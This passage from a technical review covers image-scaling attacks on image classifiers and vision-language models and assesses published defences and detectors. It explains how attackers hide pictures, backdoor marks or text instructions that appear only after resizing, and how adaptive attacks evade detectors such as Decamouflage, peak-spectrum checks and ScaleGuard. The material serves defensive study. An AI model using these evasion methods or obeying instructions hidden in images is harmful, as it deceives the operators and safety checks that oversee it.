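Next, the researchers let an attacker who knew about the filters change a growing share of the pixels in each window. The median filter worked until the attacker could change about 40% of them, and the random filter tolerated a larger share. Changing 20% was enough to produce an obvious mixture of the two pictures. Viewers in a test noticed the hidden subject in the vast majority of images made to defeat the median filter. In a few cases they named only the original subject, which counts as a success for the attacker under the study's rule. Quiring and colleagues attribute these cases to distortion so heavy that it was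 hard to recognise anything, and an image that distorted would look suspicious.

The paper's abstract states that the defence "prevents all possible attack variants", but an appendix explains that the researchers could not derive a general bound on how much an attacker must change. The amount depends on the distance between the value the attacker wants and the existing median. This distance is usually large when the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, but small when the attacker needs only slight changes in brightness.

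### When the network is also under attack

Adversarial examples consist of slight changes to an image. Gao and colleagues tested whether resizing could help an attacker hide these changes, and whether the published defences would prevent that.

They took 1,000 ImageNet photos at 672×672 pixels and shrank them to 224×224 with OpenCV's bilinear method, so β was 3. A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, labelled the result. The attacker received only the final label, without confidence scores. Gao and colleagues ran two established attacks, HSJ and Sign-OPT, against the classifier alone and then against the whole pipeline. An attack succeeded if it changed the label while staying within a strict limit, which works out to a typical change of about 0.7 of a brightness level, or roughly 52 dB. Here are the success rates after 20,000 queries per image:

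| Target | HSJ | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Pipeline without a defence | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Pipeline with median filter, attack not adapted to it | 34.0% | 34.4% |
| Pipeline with median filter, adapted attack | 67.0% | 59.4% |

Resizing without a defense turned a moderately successful attack into a very successful one. With the median filter (third row), the system was less safe than the classifier alone against an attack that took the filter into account. A weaker test, using an attack that wasn't adapted to the filter, misleadingly made the system seem safer.

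Gao and colleagues tested five defences: the two selective filters and three methods for detecting altered images. Against all but the random filter, attacking through the resize still worked better than attacking the classifier directly, so they call most of the defences ineffective. That is a little harsh on the median filter, which removed 23 of the 37 percentage points that the resize had added to HSJ's success rate and 27 of the 35 it had added to Sign-OPT's.

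The 2020 and 2022 results are compatible because they concern attacks with different goals. Quiring and colleagues found that their filters stopped an attacker from making the small copy show a different subject. Gao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the label a model gives a picture while its subject stays the same. The claim about "all possible" variants holds only for the first kind of attack.

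The random filter resisted both. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every source pixel the same weight, so the filter and the resize together behave like area scaling. In further tests that gave the attacker full access to the network, area scaling and Pillow's bilinear method also gave the attacker no extra help. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should use a resize that is robust by design instead of adding repairs in front of a weak one. A robust resize removes only the extra help, and about half of the attacks on the classifier succeeded without it, as the first row of the table shows.

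As with the original image-scaling attack, larger uploads made the undefended pipeline easier to attack. On a set of face photos, with a looser limit on changes to the image, HSJ succeeded 18.3% of the time against the classifier alone, 86.2% with β = 3 and 100% with β = 5.

Gao and colleagues also tested Tencent's commercial image-recognition service with 100 photos and 3,000 queries per photo. The attack succeeded 51.7% of the time when it exploited the resize and 21.8% when it didn't. The difference suggests that the service's resize was still vulnerable, although Tencent had said in 2019 that it was working on a fix.

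### Keeping content out and keeping content in

The inequality for area scaling means that a large change in the output requires a large change in the source. A large change in the source may still leave the output unchanged, however, if the brighter and darker pixels cancel out. Area scaling can therefore stop an attacker from inserting a new picture into the model's copy, but it can still erase a mark that a person can see in the source.

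Choosing a different kernel doesn't solve this. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined four kernels at seven ratios from 1.5 to 8, looking for exact collisions, in which two different images become identical after the resize. They either constructed a collision that fits within the normal range of pixel values or proved that their type of construction couldn't produce one:

| Kernel | Ratios with a collision | Ratios ruled out | No verdict |
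|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicubic | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Lanczos | 2 | 4 | 1 |

None of the four kernels ruled out collisions at every ratio. Box, which is the same as area scaling at whole-number ratios, allowed collisions at every ratio where the researchers could reproduce the library's arithmetic exactly. Lanczos, which has the least even weights of the four, did best. Even weights make cancellation easy, because darkening one pixel offsets brightening its neighbour by the same amount. With uneven weights, the changes that cancel are often too large to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

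Collisions are a poor reason to give up area scaling for Lanczos. Swapping the picture lets an attacker control what the model receives, whereas a collision only keeps something out of the model's input. Collisions are also hard to place in ordinary photos, and Lanczos allowed them too at ratios of 6 and 8, which an attacker can often get by choosing the size of the upload.

If a resizing method resists inserted content, an attacker can't easily make a violent picture look harmless to a safety classifier while people still see the violence. But the same method may average a threat written in small print into the background. To catch the threat, the classifier needs more pixels, for example from a larger input or from separate crops.

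### Randomised resizing

Another idea is to vary the size to which each upload is shrunk slightly and at random, so that an attacker can't prepare a file for one exact size. This should work against the simplest attacks, such as Lohn's hidden shark, which needed an exact output size.

Cakiroglu and colleagues note that a random size can also move a bicubic resize away from the whole-number ratios at which their collisions occur. Changing the ratio from 3 to 3.01 ruled out their construction for bicubic resizing, but they could still build collisions for the bilinear and box kernels.

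Randomness is also weaker protection than it looks, because an attacker can design a file to work on average across the possible outcomes. Gao and colleagues tried this against the random filter and failed only because the filter behaves like area scaling on average. A random output size doesn't provide the same protection if the scaling kernel is narrow, and it has no special effect on coarse-scale content, which can survive scaling to a range of sizes.

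Randomising the size also makes a model less predictable. A one-pixel difference can change how a VLM divides an image into tiles, which can change its answer. If a classifier and the main model each draw their own random size, they receive different pictures, so the service would have to choose one size per image and give both models the same resized copy.

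## Detecting images that change with scale

A resize that uses every pixel can defeat an image-scaling attack without anyone learning that an attack took place. A detector examines the uploaded file and flags it if the downscaled version seems to show something different. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) gives several reasons for using one. A flag alerts the operator to an attack in progress and may help to trace the attacker. A detector can also protect a proprietary system whose resizing code the operator can't change, and an organisation can use one to screen images before training a model on them.

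Unlike better resizing, detection requires somebody to decide what to do with the flagged images. Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, ten of which are attacks, and its detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the benign images. Only about one flagged image in a thousand will be an attack. Rejecting all the flagged images would annoy about 10,000 users a day, and reviewing them by hand would be expensive. The platform could instead resize them with area scaling and accept them, although that would not address coarse-scale content.

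False alarms matter less for training data. A developer can usually discard 1% of a large collection without harm, unless the discarded images are mostly of one kind, such as scanned text.

### Shrinking an image and enlarging it again

The oldest detectors shrink the upload with the same resize the model uses, enlarge the result to the original size, and compare it with the upload. Shrinking and enlarging an ordinary photo blurs it but leaves it recognisable. If the upload shows a sheep but the small copy shows a wolf, the enlarged copy also shows a wolf and differs from the upload almost everywhere.

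Xiao and colleagues proposed this check in 2019 and suggested two ways to compare the versions. One uses a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness. The other, called colour scattering, measures the average distance from the image's centre to the pixels of each brightness. Quiring and Rieck tested both on the altered training images described earlier. With false alarms held to 1%, the histogram detected 94.5% of the images with a faint trace of another picture spread over them, and colour scattering detected 48.2%. Neither could reliably detect a small hidden mark, because nearly all of the enlarged copy still matched the upload.

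Detection also dropped considerably when Quiring and Rieck designed the altered images to evade the detectors. A histogram doesn't record where each pixel is, so two quite different pictures can have almost the same histogram.

Comparing the versions pixel by pixel keeps that information. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measures the difference with the mean squared error (MSE). The MSE averaged 219 across 1,000 benign images, a typical difference of about 15 brightness levels per pixel. The paper sets the detection threshold at 1,715, or about 41 levels.

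A benign image can exceed that threshold if it has a lot of fine, high-contrast detail. On a white page where thin black strokes cover 5% of the pixels, losing all the strokes would give an MSE of about 3,250. Images of dense text, engravings or gravel are therefore more likely to cause false alarms than portraits or skies.

Kim and colleagues advised against using PSNR because its values for unaltered and altered images overlapped. But if MSE can separate the two groups, PSNR must also be able to, since it is calculated from MSE and any threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. In 2023, Quiring and colleagues found that the two measures performed identically, and they suspect an integer overflow in the earlier calculation.

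### Comparing an image with a filtered copy

Decamouflage also tests an image by filtering it without resizing it. A minimum filter replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby, so isolated dark pixels spread into solid areas. If those pixels form a hidden picture, it becomes visible, and the filtered copy no longer resembles the upload.

The filter also changes benign images a great deal. Their MSE averaged 1,952 in this test, which corresponds to a difference of about 44 brightness levels. The threshold was 5,683. Bright pictures with many small dark details, such as bare twigs against snow, seem most likely to cause false alarms.

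The 2023 study compared each upload with a copy rebuilt by the selective median filter from the previous section, which replaces only the pixels that the resize will use. In an ordinary photo, most rebuilt pixels are close to the originals. Texture elsewhere in the image can't affect the comparison, but details one pixel wide, such as stars in a night sky, might if they fall on the rebuilt pixels.

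Quiring and colleagues had more success using the structural similarity index (SSIM) for this comparison than using PSNR. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure within small areas of the two images.

### Looking for regular peaks

An image-scaling attack alters pixels at regular intervals, and regular patterns stand out in an image's frequency spectrum. If the intervals are β pixels wide, the peaks lie at frequencies of

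k/β cycles per pixel,

where k is a whole number no greater than β/2. At β = 10, for example, they lie at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The operator knows the upload's size and the model's input size, and so knows exactly where to look.

The 2023 study presents two detectors based on this. "Peak spectrum" compares the strength of the frequencies around the expected positions with that of the rest of the spectrum. "Peak distance" divides the spectrum into regions and measures how far the strongest point in each is from the expected position.

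Images that haven't been attacked can have peaks too. The study includes a photo of a radiator grille whose evenly spaced bars produce them, and woven cloth or a fence could do the same. Such peaks resemble an attack only if their spacing matches the grid. JPEG compression works in blocks 8 pixels wide, so traces of the block edges could produce peaks in the expected places when β is 8. Enlarging a photo in an editor also leaves regular traces, which forensic examiners use to estimate the scaling factor.

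Decamouflage more crudely counts the bright spots near the centre of the spectrum, wherever they are. It classifies an image with one spot as unaltered and an image with more as altered. This rule was correct for 99.3% of the unaltered images and 98.2% of the altered ones that Kim and colleagues used to set their thresholds. In the 2023 study, which used different photos, the same rule classified every image as unaltered. Quiring and colleagues point out that unaltered images can have several spots, but that would cause false alarms, so it doesn't explain the missed attacks.

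The more recent *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measures the overall balance of the spectrum by combining the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy with a measure of how evenly the spectrum is spread. It adds a second test based on the vision encoder's output. It is designed to detect adversarial perturbations, not image-scaling attacks. Overall balance is also a less specific sign of tampering than peaks at known positions, because it varies greatly between untampered images, such as those of a foggy field and a gravel path.

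### Results for changes to the whole image

Decamouflage combines its three tests by majority vote. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds on 1,000 unaltered and 1,000 altered images from a 2017 machine-learning competition, then tested them on the same number of each from Caltech 256, a separate collection of photos. The combined tests classified 99.9% of the images correctly, missing 0.2% of the attacks and raising no false alarms. Individual tests took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC.

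Those thresholds relied on examples of the attack. When Kim and colleagues set them using only benign images, they reported accuracy of 99.8% in the 2020 preprint of *Decamouflage* but 98.5% in the published version (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2021). The lower figure is the better guide because an operator rarely has samples of an attack in advance.

The 2023 study tested a wider range of resizing methods. It used 585 successful attack images, made from ImageNet photos, for each of seven combinations of library and method, covering OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow's nearest neighbour. Another 585 photos were left unaltered. Half of the images were used to set each threshold at a 1% false alarm rate, and the other half to test it. In a further test, the hidden content was only a small mark, such as a black box that covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the downscaled copy.

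Half of the test images were honest, so a detector that passes everything scores 50%. The last column below, worked out from the study's accuracy and false-alarm rates, gives the share of small marks that each detector caught:

| Detector | Accuracy, whole image changed | Accuracy, small mark | Small marks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% | 63% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% | 81% |
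| Median filter, compared by SSIM | 99.8% | 50.2% | 1% |
| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 50.4% | 2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, MSE or PSNR | 98.5% | 49.7% | under 1% |
| Median filter, compared in sections | 96.5% | 76.4% | 54% |
| Minimum filter, compared by SSIM | 85.2% | 49.8% | 1% |
| Decamouflage's peak count | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

When an attack replaced the whole picture, the best detector of each kind was right 99% to 100% of the time. The two peak detectors raised no false alarms, but each test included only about 290 unaltered photos, so their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%.

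Both peak detectors also stayed above 99.7% when the attack blended in the hidden picture at only 30% strength, while the median filter fell to 93.5%. A faint picture still requires changes on a regular grid, but the differences are smaller and so harder for a pixel comparison to find.

### Small marks and training data

Most of the methods in the table miss small marks because over 99% of the picture is unchanged. Dividing the image into sections and looking for one that differs unusually from the rest recovers part of the lost accuracy. The peak detectors do better still, because the altered pixels in a small patch have the same regular spacing as those in a large one, although the peaks are weaker. Accuracy also depends on the kind of mark. With a multicoloured box, peak spectrum's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 78.8%, which means it caught a little under 60% of the marks.

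This is a serious limitation for screening training data, where small marks are the classic way to plant a backdoor. If an attacker marks 5% of the images and the screen removes 81% of those, marked images still make up about 1% of the collection. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures, Quiring and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in 1% of the training images worked 68% of the time.

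The screen would nevertheless have flagged hundreds or thousands of images that share the same odd mark. A developer who looked at the downscaled copies would probably notice the pattern and could reject everything from that supplier. Antialiasing would have weakened the hidden marks but given the developer no reason to distrust the supplier.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The 2020 preprint of Decamouflage argues that an attacker would find it hard to evade three tests at once, but reports no attempt to do so. The 2021 abstract calls the system "highly robust" against adaptive attacks and gives changes in image size as an example, which is a much easier test than an attack redesigned around the detector.

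The 2023 study did redesign the attack, at several strengths. Here is how the peak detectors fared at one strength each. The shares caught are again worked out from the published accuracy figures:

| Detector | Change to the image | Caught before adaptation | Caught after adaptation | Adapted attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | Whole | nearly 100% | 45% | 84% |
| Peak spectrum | Small mark | 81% | 23% | 77% |
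| Peak distance | Whole | 100% | 43% | 99% |
| Peak distance | Small mark | 63% | 0% | 83% |

When the attack changed the whole image, evading detection reduced image quality. The altered files lost brightness and contrast, and their PSNR against the original photo fell from 23.5 dB to between 18 and 19.4 dB, so a person would be more likely to notice something wrong. For small marks, evading peak spectrum reduced quality much less and didn't weaken the backdoor.

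Ordinary JPEG compression, by contrast, weakened whole-image attacks more than it weakened the detector. At the strongest setting tested, peak spectrum's accuracy on these attacks was still 96%, but only 24% of them still worked. Small marks survived compression better, and the detector caught only a little over half of them.

Quiring and colleagues argue, without running new attacks, that the pixel comparisons withstand adaptive attackers. Enlarging an image uses every pixel of the small copy, so a hidden picture that appears after shrinking must also appear in the enlarged version. The median filter had already resisted adaptive attacks in their group's 2020 tests.

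The argument is convincing when the hidden picture differs greatly from the visible one. It is weaker when the two are similar, because the attacker then needs only small changes, and the small marks show that such changes may barely affect a comparison of whole images. The study recommends combining both kinds of detector with a robust resize.

### Comparing what a model reads at different sizes

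A pixel comparison can measure how much two versions of an image differ, but not whether the difference changes the image's meaning. In 2025, Zeeshan and Satti proposed checking images for consistency at several scales. Zhao and colleagues later tested a detector of this kind, called ScaleGuard, on the coarse-scale instructions described earlier.

They first tried five simpler treatments on 100 altered images: the area averaging and mild blur already mentioned, a median filter, JPEG compression followed by area averaging, and a majority vote over five copies with random parts masked. None changed the attack's success rate by more than one percentage point. The median filter failed because it covered only 3×3 pixels, and letters need much broader strokes to survive an eightfold reduction.

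ScaleGuard compares what a VLM can read in ten views of the image. One view is 512×512 pixels, and the other nine come from shrinking the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with each of three kernels. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones. One threshold sets how many small views must agree, and another sets how similar their transcripts must be.

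Zhao and colleagues calibrated these thresholds on 30 altered images and 30 matching clean ones. They required ScaleGuard to reject no more than 5% of the clean images, which in a set of 30 means one. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tested images with different background scenes:

| Attack | Altered images tested | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
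|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% (43 images) | 24.3% (17 images) | 0 of 70 |
| Adapted for one round | 40 | 42.5% (17 images) | 15.0% (6 images) | 0 of 40 |

ScaleGuard stopped about the same share of otherwise successful attacks in both tests, 26 of 43 (60%) in the first and 11 of 17 (65%) in the second. The success rate in the second row is lower mainly because the attack designed with knowledge of ScaleGuard was weaker to begin with.

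The adaptation therefore did little to help the attack get past the detector. But the researchers adapted the attack only once, by briefly retraining their image generator on eight images that ScaleGuard had missed, and a determined attacker would keep going. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defences, recommends increasing the effort until the attack stops improving, for example by checking that twice as many steps bring no further gain. One round of retraining can't show when the attack would stop improving.

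Experience with other defences also suggests caution. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The figure for clean images is based on 70 images. The 40 in the second test used some of the same scenes, so they add little independent evidence. None of the 70 was rejected, but the true rejection rate could still be about 4%, or 40,000 images a day on a platform that receives a million. The clean images were also matched to the attack images and didn't represent what people normally upload. A mosaic or a crowd photographed from above may contain large letters that a model reads only in a small copy. A model might also report the same nonexistent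 words in several blurry views.

The result also depends on how strictly the researchers judge whether a model has recovered the instruction. When they required an exact match, attack success still fell with ScaleGuard, from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the second. However, the second comparison involves only seven successful attacks, so the difference could be due to chance. ScaleGuard also needs ten VLM readings per image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long these take.

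### Which detector suits which effect

Pixel-level detectors work best against aliasing. They use the model's actual resize, so they test the same copy the attacker prepared, and they work equally well whether it shows a wolf or a sentence. ScaleGuard checks only for text, and only at its own three sizes. It would probably miss words that appear only when the image is resized to exactly 299×299 with a narrow kernel, unless the operator added that resize to its views.

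The advantage is reversed for coarse-scale content. The hidden letters are already part of the full-size picture, so shrinking and enlarging it gives a blurred version of the same picture. The pixel difference is mostly lost texture, as it would be for an ordinary photo of leaves. The attack also doesn't have to alter pixels on a regular grid, so there may be no peaks to find. ScaleGuard can detect such letters because it checks what a model reads. Adaptive View Retrieval, described earlier, also checks meaning, but it compares several views with known symbols, so it can find pictures as well as words.

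Neither kind of detector is much use against erasure. If a solid black mark of 100×20 pixels on a white area of a 12-megapixel photo disappears, it adds at most about 11 to the MSE, while benign images averaged 219 in the Decamouflage test. ScaleGuard ignores text that vanishes as the image shrinks, because it rejects only text that appears. Reversing this rule would flag almost every photographed document with small print.
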